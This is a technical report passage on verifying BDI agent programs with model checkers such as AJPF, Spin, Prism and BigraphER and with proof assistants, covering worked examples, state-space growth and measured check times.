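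The lookup also distinguishes not believing that it is raining from believing that it is not raining. The first is true if "raining" is missing from the store, while the second requires an entry saying that it is not raining. An agent without a rain sensor would therefore satisfy "always, not B(*agent*, *raining*)" in any weather. To state a property about the weather, an engineer has to use P(*raining*), which refers to the environment.

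### The checking procedure

A check has six parts.

1. **Negate the property.** AJPF looks for a run that violates the property, which is a run that satisfies its negation. The negation of "eventually, the agent believes it is home" is "always, the agent does not believe it is home".

2. **Turn the negation into an automaton.** The automaton is a small diagram of states with arrows between them, and it follows a run one program state at a time. Some of its states are marked as accepting. A *Büchi automaton*, the type that AJPF uses, accepts an infinite run if it can pass through accepting states again and again while following it. Any run of the program that it accepts is a counterexample to the property.

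3. **Run the program and the automaton together.** After each reasoning cycle, AJPF works out which simple statements are true and moves the automaton accordingly. The automaton runs inside JPF's virtual machine, so whenever JPF saves or restores a state, it saves or restores the program and the automaton as a pair.

4. **Branch at every choice.** The environment may offer different percepts or let an action either succeed or fail, and several agents may be ready to run. JPF tries each option in turn.

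5. **Compare each state with those already visited.** If the program and the automaton are both in a combination of states that JPF has met before, it has no need to explore what follows again.

6. **Backtrack or report.** If the automaton has no arrow that it can follow, no continuation of this run can violate the property, so JPF goes back to the last choice with an untried option. If the run has entered a loop that passes through an accepting state, or the program has stopped with the automaton in one, AJPF reports a violation and the steps that led to it. If no untried options remain, the property holds.

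The comparison in the fifth part works only if states that are the same for practical purposes are also the same in memory. If an interpreter counted the cycles it had run, the counter would differ after every cycle, so JPF would never match a state to an earlier one and would follow a loop forever. AJPF's developers mark such data so that JPF ignores it when comparing states.

### A worked example

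The following program is a shortened version of the go-home agent in a notation close to Gwendolen's.

```
Name:      commuter
Beliefs:   bicycle
Goals:     !a home

Plans:
1    +!a home : {~B at_station}   <-  walk
2    +!a home : {B train}         <-  ride
3    +!a home : {B bicycle}       <-  cycle
```

"!a home" is an achievement goal. Each plan begins with its trigger, "+!a home", followed by its context condition in braces and its single action. "B" means "believes" and "~B" means "does not believe". If a plan finishes and the agent still does not believe it is home, the interpreter again chooses the first applicable plan in the list.

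The agent starts at the office, and its bicycle stays there. The environment model is a short Java program that determines what each action does.

| Action | Effect in the environment model |
|---|---|
| walk | the agent perceives "at_station"; the model chooses whether it also perceives "train" |
| ride | the agent perceives "home", and no longer perceives "at_station" or "train" |
| cycle | from the office, the agent perceives "home"; from the station, nothing changes |

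The only choice in the model is whether there is a train. If we ignore cycles in which the interpreter only does bookkeeping, the program can reach five states.

| State | Beliefs, besides "bicycle" | Last action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 if there is a train, 3 if there is not |
| 1 | at_station, train | walk | 2 |
| 2 | home | ride | none; the agent has finished |
| 3 | at_station | walk | 4 |
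| 4 | at_station | cycle | 4 |

The first property to check is

Eventually B(*commuter*, *home*)

Its negation is "always, not B(*commuter*, *home*)". The automaton for this negation has one state, which is accepting, and an arrow from that state to itself that the automaton can follow only while the agent does not believe it is home.

Suppose JPF first tries the option with a train. The agent walks to the station (state 1) and rides home (state 2). It now believes "home", so the automaton cannot continue, and no violation can come from this branch. JPF returns to the choice and tries the option without a train. The agent walks to the station (state 3). Plan 1 no longer applies because the agent is at the station, and Plan 2 does not apply because there is no train. The agent still believes it has a bicycle, so it selects Plan 3 and tries to cycle (state 4). Nothing changes, the goal is still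 in force, and the agent selects Plan 3 again. JPF recognises state 4. The run has entered a loop, and the automaton has been in its accepting state throughout, so the property fails. The counterexample is

0 → 3 → 4 → 4 → 4 → …

This is the bicycle fault. Nobody had to suspect it beforehand, since the property mentions neither the bicycle nor the station. The repeated state shows that the agent will never get home, so the check doesn't need the time limit that a tester would have to set.

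The second property is

Always (if P(*train*), then eventually B(*commuter*, *home*))

A run violates this property if the agent at some point perceives a train and from then on never believes it is home. The automaton for the negated property has two states. It starts in a non-accepting state, where it can stay whatever happens. When the agent perceives a train and does not believe it is home, the automaton can also move to an accepting state, where it can remain only while the agent does not believe it is home.

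In state 1, the automaton may be in either of its two states, and AJPF tracks both. When the agent reaches home in state 2, only the waiting state remains possible. In the branch without a train, the automaton never leaves the waiting state, so the endless cycling does not count as a violation. JPF finishes its search without finding a loop through the accepting state, so the property holds.

### Changing the program

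Adding plans does not easily repair the fault. A fourth plan that takes the bus would make no difference if it came last in the list, because Plan 3 would still apply at the station and the agent would keep choosing it. The interpreters that Winikoff and Cranefield analyse would exclude the plan already tried, but Gwendolen's default rule does not.

Adding "~B at_station" to Plan 3 stops the pointless cycling, but without the bus plan the first property would still fail because the agent would have no applicable plan at the station. The first property holds with both changes and an environment model in which the bus always runs.

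The order of the plans also matters. If Plans 2 and 3 of the original program were swapped, an agent that saw a train would try to cycle anyway, and the second property would fail. AJPF runs the interpreter's own selection rule, so a proof for one order of plans does not apply to another.

### Loops and long runs

The number of paths does not limit this method as it limits all-paths testing. The commuter program can try to cycle any number of times, so it has infinitely many paths of different lengths if a tester may stop it after any cycle. JPF covers all of them with five program states. It explores what follows from each state only once, so different paths that lead to the same state merge.

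The number of distinct states must be finite, though. If the commuter added a new belief after each attempt to cycle, such as "attempt 1 failed", then "attempt 2 failed", no state would repeat, and JPF would search until it ran out of time or memory.

### When the checks take place

AJPF checks the property at the end of a reasoning cycle, not after each change to the agent's data. This saves a lot of work, but Bordini, Dennis and colleagues warn that users must avoid properties that depend on what happens within a cycle.

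A small program by Dennis and Farwer shows how this can matter. Its agent has the goal of picking something up, and believes that a block is available and that its hands are empty. Its only plan adds the belief that it has picked up the block, then removes the belief that its hands are empty. The property "eventually, the agent believes it has picked up the block" holds. The property "always, the agent does not believe both that it has picked up the block and that its hands are empty" fails, because the agent believes both between those two steps.

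Gwendolen carries out one step per cycle, so the two changes take two cycles, and a check at the end of the first finds the contradictory beliefs. If an interpreter made both changes in a single cycle, a check at the end of that cycle would show that the property held. The contradiction matters only if something can act on it between the two changes, such as another plan that needs empty hands.

### Programs with several agents

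When several agents run at once, JPF also explores the orders in which they can take turns. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), AJPF's scheduler keeps a list of the active agents, and the search branches over which of them runs next.

This caused a problem in the early versions. Dennis and Farwer wrote a program in which one agent asks another to pick something up. They could not prove that the first agent eventually believes the job is done, because JPF included runs in which the second agent never got a turn. JPF does not require fair scheduling, so such runs are possible in principle, but they are a poor guide to how the agents would behave on a working computer.

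The remedy was to make an agent sleep when it has nothing to do, so that other agents can run. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues later proved the corresponding property for a similar pair of agents. A new interpreter needs a similar rule, or "eventually" properties may fail for reasons unrelated to the agents' plans.

### What the search covers

When AJPF reports that a property holds, it has examined every behaviour the program can have with the given interpreter and environment model. In the worked example, there are two possible evenings, one with a train and one without. The environment model leaves out rain, bus strikes and a train that breaks down halfway, so the result does not cover them.

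The environment model is like a tester's stub, except that a stub supplies one outcome for each action in a test, while the model can include several. JPF tries every outcome in the model and no others. If the model also allowed "ride" to fail and leave the agent at the station, the second property would no longer hold, because the ride might fail every time. If the model never made a train available, the property would hold for any program, including one with no plans.

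The model of the environment has to be a Java program, even if the real environment is a street or a factory. For a robot, an engineer writes a simplified version of its physical surroundings. If the agents run on several computers, the engineer also has to simulate the network within a single program, because AJPF can check only one program on one machine.

AJPF runs the interpreter as part of the check, which is an advantage over the earlier translations. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) stresses that AJPF checks the same program code that the agent will run in operation. An error in the interpreter could therefore show up as a violation if it affects the property being checked.

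The advantage is smaller if the agent will run on a different platform. The MCAPL project's web page, *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*, listed "provably correct" translations from existing languages as an aim. By 2011, Dennis and colleagues had not proved that their GOAL interpreter matched the published definition of the language, and they had deliberately implemented a variant of the language. The GOAL chapter in the 2024 manual still describes how the AIL version differs from the standard one. A team that checks a GOAL program with AJPF and then deploys it on another GOAL platform must make sure that none of those differences affects the program.

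## How large a program can be model checked?

The commuter program has infinitely many paths but only five states, so JPF can check it completely. For a model checker, the number of paths matters less than the number of distinct states and the time needed to generate each one. AJPF takes a long time to generate each state, and the programs it has checked are small.

### Paths that lead to the same state

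This example is an illustration, not a published result. A plan consists of three goals in sequence, each with two one-action plans, *a* and *b*. Each goal has 4 successful paths and 2 failed ones, so the sequence has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 successful paths. It has 2 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 4 × 2 = 42 failed paths, because a run can fail at the first, second or third goal.

To count states instead, suppose that choosing a plan and running its action is a single step, and that the agent keeps no record of how it achieved earlier goals. While the agent works on a goal, it is in one of three states: it has tried neither plan, only *a* has failed, or only *b* has failed. Three goals give nine such states, and adding one state for overall success and one for overall failure makes 11.

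All four successful paths through the first goal lead to the same state, where the agent is about to start the second goal. JPF explores what follows from that state once, whereas all-paths testing explores it four times, once for each path. Each additional goal multiplies the number of successful paths by four but adds only three states.

By the same method of counting, the regular tree with 62 actions has about 25 trillion paths but only 293 states, and the one with 363 actions has about 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ paths but only 10,665 states. A state in these trees consists of the agent's position and, for each goal under way, the set of plans that have already failed. It does not include the order in which those plans failed or the step at which each one failed.

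These state counts assume that actions have no lasting effect on the agent's beliefs or its environment, which is often false. For example, where the go-home agent ends up depends on which step of its train plan fails. A model checker treats these outcomes as separate states because their stored data differ, so it can find the bicycle fault. Testers who treat a sub-goal as independent of history must judge whether such differences matter.

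### What makes the number of states grow

The number of states grows quickly again if the agent records more of its history. If it records which plan achieved each goal, it can start the second goal in two different states and the third in four, and the total for three goals rises from 11 to 36. If it also records every failed attempt in order, no two paths merge, and there are 169 states, more than the number of paths.

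Pursuing goals at the same time has a larger effect. If a failed goal does not stop the rest, each goal can be in any of five conditions (the three described above, achieved, or failed) regardless of the others, so three concurrent goals have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states.

| Goals | Paths, goals in sequence | States, no record kept | States, agent remembers which plan worked | States, goals pursued concurrently |
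|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 11 | 36 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,747,626 | 32 | 5,116 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 62 | 5,242,876 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |

Percepts also multiply the number of states. If the environment can present any combination of ten yes-or-no percepts in every state, the original 11 states become 11 × 2¹⁰, or 11,264. A program with few plans can therefore be hard to check if it has many sensors.

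### Measured sizes and times

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to check Gwendolen agents that control satellites flying in formation. They ran the checks on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The state counts below are for the program and the property automaton together.

| Agent and conditions | States | Time |
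|---|---|---|
| One satellite, thrusters never fail | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Satellite taking instructions from a leader | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

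The first and third rows differ mainly in the environment. The agent can receive two different percepts in the first and eight in the third, including reports that each thruster has broken. The third has about 500 times as many states, although the two checks also used different properties.

Even these figures depend on restricting the inputs. A satellite can take eight possible positions, but the single-satellite checks used only one, the middle of the line. Dennis and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that reasoning takes no time, so they let percepts change only when the agent acted. They report that even relatively few percepts produce a very large number of combinations.

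The property being checked can also add states. In the second row, the property included assumptions about how one thruster responds to repair. Adding the same assumptions for the other two thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. In their 2011 paper on AJPF, Dennis and colleagues checked six properties of one program in which three agents bid for a task. The number of states ranged from 79 to 294, depending mainly on how the property combined its temporal operators. Adding agents to the program made the number of states grow exponentially.

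In the satellite checks, AJPF explored between about one and seven states per second. The largest of these checks ran at 3.5 states per second. At that rate, a million states would take over three days and a billion nine years. The 10,665 states of the tree with 363 actions would take about 50 minutes, although AJPF would not divide the run into exactly the same steps.

Dennis and colleagues also compared AJPF with earlier tools on a program in which two robots on Mars collect and burn garbage.

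| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, after translation from AgentSpeak | 333,413 | 65 s |
| JPF, after translation from AgentSpeak | 236,946 | 18 h |
| AJPF, with the program rewritten in Gwendolen | 23,655 | 9 h |

AJPF explored far fewer states than Spin but took about 500 times as long. Spin handled roughly 5,000 states per second, while AJPF took more than a second per state. These ratios are rough because the runs date from different years and JPF changed in between. Still, cutting the time per state would probably help AJPF at least as much as cutting the number of states.

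### A virtual machine inside a virtual machine

AJPF is slow partly because so many layers of software separate an agent's plan from the processor. A Gwendolen plan runs on an interpreter written in Java. That interpreter runs on JPF's virtual machine, which is itself a Java program running on an ordinary Java virtual machine.

When the agent looks for an applicable plan, the interpreter may search the agent's beliefs, apply inference rules and match variables. On an ordinary virtual machine this takes very little time. Under AJPF, the outer machine simulates each instruction the inner one executes, and a single step from one state to the next can take many instructions, so time does not rise steadily with the number of states. In the satellite study, one check of the leader agent covered 1,381 states in 18 minutes and another covered 1,563 in 11 minutes. Dennis and colleagues found that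 generating states was much slower when the agent had to do a lot of logical inference.

AJPF's developers have reduced this overhead in several ways. They mark some code as *atomic*, so JPF does not branch within it. Doing this for the start-up code made checks significantly faster, because JPF would otherwise set up the agents again in every possible order. JPF also merges instructions that affect only one thread into a single step, because the order in which other threads run does not affect those instructions.

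A later version of AJPF moved the property check from the inner machine to the outer one. Dennis, Fisher and Webster's *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* describes how AJPF builds a compact copy of the state graph in the outer machine as JPF explores the program. Each state in the copy is a number with a list of true-or-false values, such as whether the agent believes it has arrived. The inner machine computes these values from the agent's beliefs and goals, and the outer machine copies them and runs the property automaton on them. The outer machine runs much faster, but the inner one still has to run the agent program to generate the graph.

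### Exporting the state graph to Spin

Dennis and colleagues adapted AJPF to write out the compact graph in Promela, the input language of another model checker, Spin. Unlike the early translations of AgentSpeak, the exported file contains only numbered states, the values of the statements in the property, and the steps between states.

The export was tested on a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites. The first property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Each later property made this conditional on one more assumption, for example that a satellite told to take up a position eventually reports that it is there. The tests ran on a 2.8 GHz Intel Core i7 MacBook with 8 GB of memory. These are four of the six results.

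| Property | AJPF alone | Generating the graph for export | Spin | Total with export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | ran out of stack space | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

For a single property, exporting the graph to Spin made almost no difference to the total time. Spin took less than 2% of it, and AJPF took the rest to generate the graph. Memory use was around 410 MB with or without the export, well within the computer's capacity.

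In an earlier workshop paper, *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster reported that property 5 took 9 minutes 22 seconds with AJPF alone and 8 minutes 37 seconds with Spin, which suggested a small gain. Both papers describe the same model of computer, but the times in the later paper are more than twice as long. Given that difference, a gain or loss of a few seconds for one property means little.

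Exporting the graph to Spin has a clear advantage when a team checks several properties of the same program. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check the first five properties because it generated the graph again for each one. Generating a single graph with all the statements and then running Spin six times would take about 23 minutes, if Spin's times stayed about the same. Spin could also build the automaton for the sixth property, which AJPF could not.

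Exporting the graph to Spin also has drawbacks. When AJPF checks an "eventually" property itself, it can stop following a run as soon as the property becomes true. An exported graph must also be usable to check other properties, so AJPF has to explore the whole state space. For systems that need certification, a regulator may require evidence that Spin is reliable, as well as evidence about AJPF.

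### Exporting to Prism

Spin, like AJPF, gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the model checker Prism can calculate the probability that a property holds. To use Prism, Dennis and colleagues added a way to specify the probability of each option at a choice in the environment model. In normal use, the program picks one option at random, but AJPF follows every option and labels each branch of the graph with its probability.

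The example is an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft and has a radar that detects approaching aircraft 90% of the time. Prism used the exported graph to calculate a 90% probability that the agent takes evasive action when a collision threatens. This is the expected result, so it mainly serves as a check that the export works.

The example also gives some of the few published figures that include program size. A simple version of the program had 3 plans, and a more complex one had 22, divided between the aircraft and an air traffic controller. The tests ran on a 2.6 GHz laptop with 16 GB of memory.

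| Program | States exported | AJPF time | AJPF memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple aircraft, 3 plans | 16 | 1 s | 235 MB |
| Complex aircraft, 22 plans | 42 | 3 s | 427 MB |
| Complex aircraft, most extra interactions | 408 | 19 s | 488 MB |

The last row is an extended version in which the agent interacts more with its environment at the start of the run. Those interactions increased the number of states almost tenfold, so the number of plans alone would have been a poor predictor of the size of the check. Prism then took 1.3 seconds in every case and used less than half a megabyte.

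### Removing irrelevant plans

*Property-based slicing* shrinks the program before model checking begins. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues published a slicing method for AgentSpeak in 2009, and Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher later worked on the same idea.

The slicing tool starts from the beliefs, goals and actions in the property and keeps every plan that can affect them. It then keeps every plan that can affect what those plans depend on, such as the beliefs in their context conditions. It repeats this step until it finds nothing new, then removes the plans it has not kept.

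For example, suppose the commuter agent also has plans for ordering groceries, which do not affect its journey. To check that the agent eventually gets home, the tool keeps the plans for walking, riding and cycling and removes the rest. In the illustration with three concurrent goals, removing one irrelevant goal would reduce the states from 125 to 25. Slicing would not help with the original commuter program, because all three of its plans affect whether the agent gets home.

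A plan can also affect the verification result without changing any relevant belief. If the agent could get stuck ordering groceries forever and never return to its journey, removing the grocery plans would hide a real violation. A slicing method must therefore also account for how the interpreter shares time between intentions.

Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2011 that program model checking depends heavily on reductions such as slicing, but that they had not yet built slicing into the AIL. Slicing is also hard to combine with exporting, because a slice is made for one property, while an exported graph saves time only if several properties can use it.

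### Using the language's own interpreter

Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk instead built a GOAL model checker directly on the language's interpreter, which generates the agent's next states. The checker therefore does not have to simulate a whole Java virtual machine or store data unrelated to the agent.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* reports that its tool was faster than both AJPF and a checker based on Maude, a language for describing how systems change from one state to another. The comparison used a single agent that moves blocks, with no uncertainty about the effects of its actions. The tool had been tried only on single agents and had no techniques for reducing the number of states. The results are good evidence that AJPF's layers slow it down, but they do not show that the approach would work for large programs.

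The vGOAL work combines this approach with exporting. vGOAL is a language based on GOAL for specifying decisions. Its translator generates a state graph using the same decision-making code as its interpreter, then passes the graph to established model checkers. The translator calculates the agents' decisions in a given state only once and reuses them if the state recurs while the agents are pursuing a later goal.

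Each of these tools works for one language, and some of AJPF's slowness is the price of supporting several.

### Checking one agent at a time

The satellite study avoided some of the growth by checking the agents separately. It checked the leader on the assumption that each satellite would eventually report that it was in position. Another check showed that a satellite sends this report if its manoeuvres succeed. Together, the two results show that the leader eventually believes the formation is complete, provided that the manoeuvres succeed and messages arrive.

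The checks in the table covered 1,381 states for the leader and 472 for a satellite. One leader and four satellites could in principle be in about 7 × 10¹³ combinations of those states. Most would probably never occur, but a joint check would have to determine which ones do. Checking each agent separately is manageable because each check replaces the other agents with messages that may or may not arrive.

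Winikoff and Cranefield see a similar opportunity within a single agent. A successful check of a sub-goal covers every possibility in its model, so an engineer can combine it with checks of other sub-goals. The combination is valid only if the model includes every situation in which the rest of the program can post the sub-goal.

### Is the limit still the same?

Winikoff and Cranefield wrote in 2014 that model checking of agent programs was "still limited to quite small systems". But they considered it promising because model checkers can cover many cases without examining each one separately.

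Later evidence gives little reason to change that judgement. The largest check in the AJPF studies described above is still the one from 2011, with 23,655 states. *Model Checking of vGOAL* found in 2024 that case studies for agent languages were still relatively simple and conceptual, and its own experiments used a logistics system with three mobile robots. In 2026, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still recommended AJPF for checking an agent's high-level decisions, noting that the check takes place before deployment and so does not slow the agent down in use. A check that takes hours may therefore be acceptable, though not one that takes years.

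Faster computers only modestly increase the size of the programs that can be checked. If each new yes-or-no percept doubles the number of states, a computer that is ten times faster can check a program with only three more percepts in the same time.

The Daimler workflow program had 85 plans, about four times as many as the aircraft program's 22. That difference alone might be manageable, since retrying plans adds far fewer states than paths. The Daimler program's 100 or so context variables would probably be the greater difficulty. If even 30 of them were yes-or-no facts that could vary independently, they would have about a billion combinations, and AJPF would need years to explore them at the speeds measured in the satellite study.

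## What other ways are there to prove a BDI program correct?

AJPF checks a program by running it together with its interpreter, which makes every state slow to generate. Some researchers instead write the rules of a BDI language in a general mathematical notation and explore the behaviour those rules allow. Others prove properties by logical deduction, which doesn't require visiting states one by one.

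### Modelling the language instead of the interpreter

*Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) uses the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a BDI language that extends AgentSpeak. About twenty rules define what a CAN agent may do next, and they leave out implementation details such as data structures. Archibald and colleagues start from these rules because checking a program on an interpreter shows only how it behaves on that interpreter, which may differ from the language's definition. For example, CAN's rules let an agent choose any applicable plan, while Gwendolen takes the first one in the list, so a property that holds under CAN's rules holds for every order of the plans.

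One method is to express the rules of the BDI language CAN as *bigraphs*, diagrams devised by the computer scientist Robin Milner. A bigraph has nested boxes and links between boxes that may be far apart. A *reaction rule* consists of two partial diagrams. Wherever the first matches part of the current diagram, the rule may replace that part with the second. For a CAN agent, the diagram has separate regions for beliefs, waiting events, intentions and plans. A tool called BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way and passes the resulting state graph to Prism, a model checker that AJPF can also export to.

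### Failed plans and interleaved intentions

Archibald and colleagues' running example is an agent that has to travel to a conference and can drive or fly. If the agent selects the plan to drive, the model puts this plan in a box labelled "Try" with the plans it did not select. A marker then moves inwards through the boxes to the plan's first action, starting the car. The action's pre-condition is that the car works, which the agent does not believe. A rule replaces the action with a failure marker, and another deletes the failed plan and moves on to the remaining ones. The agent tests their context conditions against its current beliefs and selects the flight.

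This is the retry scheme that Winikoff and Cranefield analyse, but with fewer ways to fail. In the bigraph model, an action fails only if its precondition is false, and otherwise it changes the agent's beliefs exactly as the programmer specified. The model has no separate environment that could cancel a flight after the agent has booked it.

Interleaving is simpler to add. At each step, the agent may handle a pending event or advance any one of its intentions, and BigraphER explores every option. A single plan can also contain two parts that run concurrently. The rules advance one part at a time, and if either part fails, the pair fails immediately.

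Building the model also revealed that two published definitions of CAN differ on how an agent replaces a failed plan. In one, the agent drops the failed plan in one step and selects another in a later step, so its beliefs can change in between. In the other, it does both in the same step. For the go-home agent, this difference could determine whether it notices that the rain has stopped before it chooses its next plan.

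Archibald and colleagues' main task was to prove by hand, in 18 lemmas, that for every step CAN allows, some finite sequence of reaction rules has the same result. The model therefore includes every behaviour of the language, which is necessary for a claim about all executions. The theorem does not rule out extra behaviour in the model, so an engineer should still check that a reported fault can occur in the program. The earlier translation of AgentSpeak into Promela had no such proof.

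### A drone with two tasks

One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that surveys an area after a volcanic eruption. It has to analyse dust and take photographs, and its plan runs these tasks concurrently. Each task has three actions, and the two share memory and storage.

| Task | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | collect dust (needs memory and occupies it) | analyse | send results (needs storage, then frees both) |
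| Photographs | focus the camera | save shots (needs storage and occupies it) | compress shots (needs memory, then frees both) |

Suppose the agent collects dust and then saves its photographs. The dust task now needs the storage that the photographs occupy, and the photograph task needs the memory that the dust data occupy, so neither can continue. In CAN, an action whose pre-condition is false fails instead of waiting. Neither task has another plan, so the whole mission fails.

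If the agent has selected both plans before it acts, the six actions can interleave in 20 orders, and only five of these avoid the clash. Each task works alone, so testing the tasks separately would not reveal the fault.

The model has 731 states. BigraphER took 20 seconds to generate them on a laptop, and Prism took a hundredth of a second to find that the mission does not always succeed. These are the results for all four examples.

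| Example | States | Time to generate | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol that resumes after each interruption | 239 | 7 s | yes |
| Dust and photographs in one intention | 731 | 20 s | no |
| Dust and photographs as two intentions | 856 | 15 s | could not be stated |
| Fetching an object, with plans for malfunctions | 644 | 80 s | yes |

The third row shows a limit in the CAN language itself. CAN doesn't name intentions, and it removes each one when it finishes, whether it succeeded or failed. When two intentions are under way, a property therefore cannot specify which of them has to succeed. Archibald and colleagues recommend adding identifiers, which they consider straightforward.

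BigraphER generated 8 to 57 states per second, compared with one to seven in AJPF's satellite checks. The comparison is rough because the computers were about a decade apart, and many of the bigraph states are bookkeeping steps that AJPF would not count. The programs checked with BigraphER are also no larger than those AJPF has checked.

### A tool for programmers who don't know bigraphs

Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues automate the whole process in *CAN-verify*. The tool first checks a CAN program for simpler mistakes, such as an action that the program uses but never defines, or an event that no plan handles. It then translates the program into a bigraph, runs BigraphER and passes the result to Prism.

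By default, CAN-verify checks whether the task succeeds in all executions or in some, and whether it fails in all or in some. When Xu and colleagues ran it on the drone program, the check for success in all executions failed. They then made the agent finish the dust task before starting the photographs, ran the tool again and found that the mission always succeeded. The programmer still had to work out the cause of the failure, because the tool reported only that some executions fail.

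*CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) lets users add properties in English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds". The wording must match a fixed sentence exactly, apart from gaps for the names of beliefs. Users can also check that something bad never happens by asking whether the matching belief eventually holds in some execution, in which case the answer should be no. But a property of the form "whenever the agent sees a train, it eventually gets home" has to be written in a temporal logic, which requires some of the training that the tool is meant to make unnecessary.

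A program can also list several sets of starting beliefs, which the tool checks in turn. The 2025 paper gives the example of an agent that travels to work by car, by bus if it has no car, or on foot if there is also a bus strike. Three sets of beliefs cover these cases. But someone has to write out each set, which would be impractical for a program with as many context variables as Daimler's.

The number of states remains a problem. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues tested a robot that cleans and inspects every floor of a building. As they added floors, up to about 20, the time to build the model rose exponentially from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. They do not consider this a problem in practice, because programmers would use the tool during design. That is reasonable for 20 floors, but if the time kept growing exponentially, a modestly taller building would take days.

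### From "can it fail?" to "how often?"

Most real agents can fail, so checking whether an agent always succeeds will often just give the answer "no". *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, therefore extends CAN so that Prism can calculate the probability that an agent completes an intention. Each action now has several possible outcomes, each with a probability. For example, trying to open a door might add the belief "the door is open" 95% of the time and change nothing otherwise. If nothing changes, the plan still continues, but its next action, walking through the door, fails because its pre-condition is false. The agent then tries another plan.

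The agent also has to choose which event to take up, which plan to use and which intention to advance. *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) lets the programmer give probabilities for the choice of plan and intention. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues) instead leaves the choices open, which produces a *Markov decision process*, a model in which some steps are choices and others are random. A model checker can then find the highest and lowest probability of success over all ways of choosing, and the choices that produce them.

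An example invented for this report shows why the choices matter. An agent at the office can take the train or cycle. Trains run on 90% of evenings. The agent's bicycle has a flat tyre on 20% of evenings, independently of whether trains are running, and the agent discovers the flat before it leaves.

- If it tries the train first, it succeeds on 90% of evenings. On the others it is at the station without its bicycle.
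- If it tries the bicycle first, it succeeds on 80% of evenings. On the remaining 20% it can still walk to the station, where a train runs nine times out of ten, so it succeeds on 98% in total.

An ordinary model checker would show that the agent can fail with either order. The probabilistic one gives a minimum of 90% and a maximum of 98%, and shows that the bicycle should be tried first. It also accounts for the effects of a failed plan, which Winikoff and Cranefield's calculation did not.

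Archibald and colleagues apply the method to a rover and to a factory robot that wraps products in cheap or expensive bags to keep them from decaying. They find the choices that give the robot the highest probability of success and the rover the best score. They describe both examples as simple. The answers also depend on the probabilities the programmer supplies. If trains ran on only half of all evenings, the agent would succeed on 90% of evenings, even with the better order.

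### Proof by deduction

A *proof assistant* is a program in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani write that researchers have used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise and verify agents written in GOAL, and cite Jensen's *Machine-Checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022).

In the block-delivery assignment from the GOAL testing studies, for example, an engineer could prove that the agent never holds two blocks. At the start it holds none. Only the "pick up" rule adds a block, and its condition requires the agent to be holding nothing. No step can therefore make the property false, so it is always true. Engineers call such a property an *invariant*. The argument has one case for each rule and covers any number of blocks and rooms, which Winikoff's tests could not do.

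Proving that the agent eventually finishes is harder. The engineer needs a quantity that keeps falling until the job is done, such as the number of blocks still to deliver. The proof would fail for the student program that kept returning for block 44, because going after a block it has already delivered doesn't reduce the number left.

A proof requires the engineer to find the invariant and the decreasing quantity, whereas model checking requires only the property. GOAL programs are also easier to prove correct than programs in most BDI languages, because they consist of rules and the proof doesn't have to account for retrying failed plans. For a language like CAN, the engineer would have to reason about which plans the agent has already tried and what they changed.

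### A market in Soda and Lean

Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, argue that proof assistants deserve more attention. They say that testing is not enough for such changeable systems, and that model checking can be just as impractical because of combinatorial explosion. They cite Winikoff and Cranefield for this, but Winikoff and Cranefield counted paths, not states. The growth in the number of states, as with the patrol robot, would support the point better. Their other argument is stronger. Model checkers are usually limited to particular kinds of property, while a proof assistant can handle almost anything a person can state and prove.

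Proof assistants do not accept the languages in which engineers write software. One way around this is to write the program in Soda, a language with two translators. One translates Soda into Scala, which runs alongside ordinary Java software, and the other translates it into Lean, a proof assistant. The programmer writes each function once in Soda and adds the proofs in Lean.

Their example is a market in which agents buy and sell items through a trusted mediator. The market keeps a list of accounts and a list of items, and a sale updates entries in both. Mendez and Kampik prove that updating an entry does not change the length of a list. The proof has three cases:

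1. The list is empty. The update returns an empty list, so the length is the same.
2. The entry to change is the first. The update replaces it and leaves the rest alone.
3. The entry is further along. The update keeps the first entry and updates the rest, which is a shorter list. If the length stays the same for the shorter list, it stays the same for the whole.

This proof is by induction, so it holds for lists of any length. There is also a proof that two ways of computing a list's length always agree. The proofs can therefore use the one that is simple to reason about but would crash on a list of 10,000 entries, while the program uses the efficient one. The market handled about 4,000 transactions per second with 2,048 users and 16,384 items, so verified code need not be slow.

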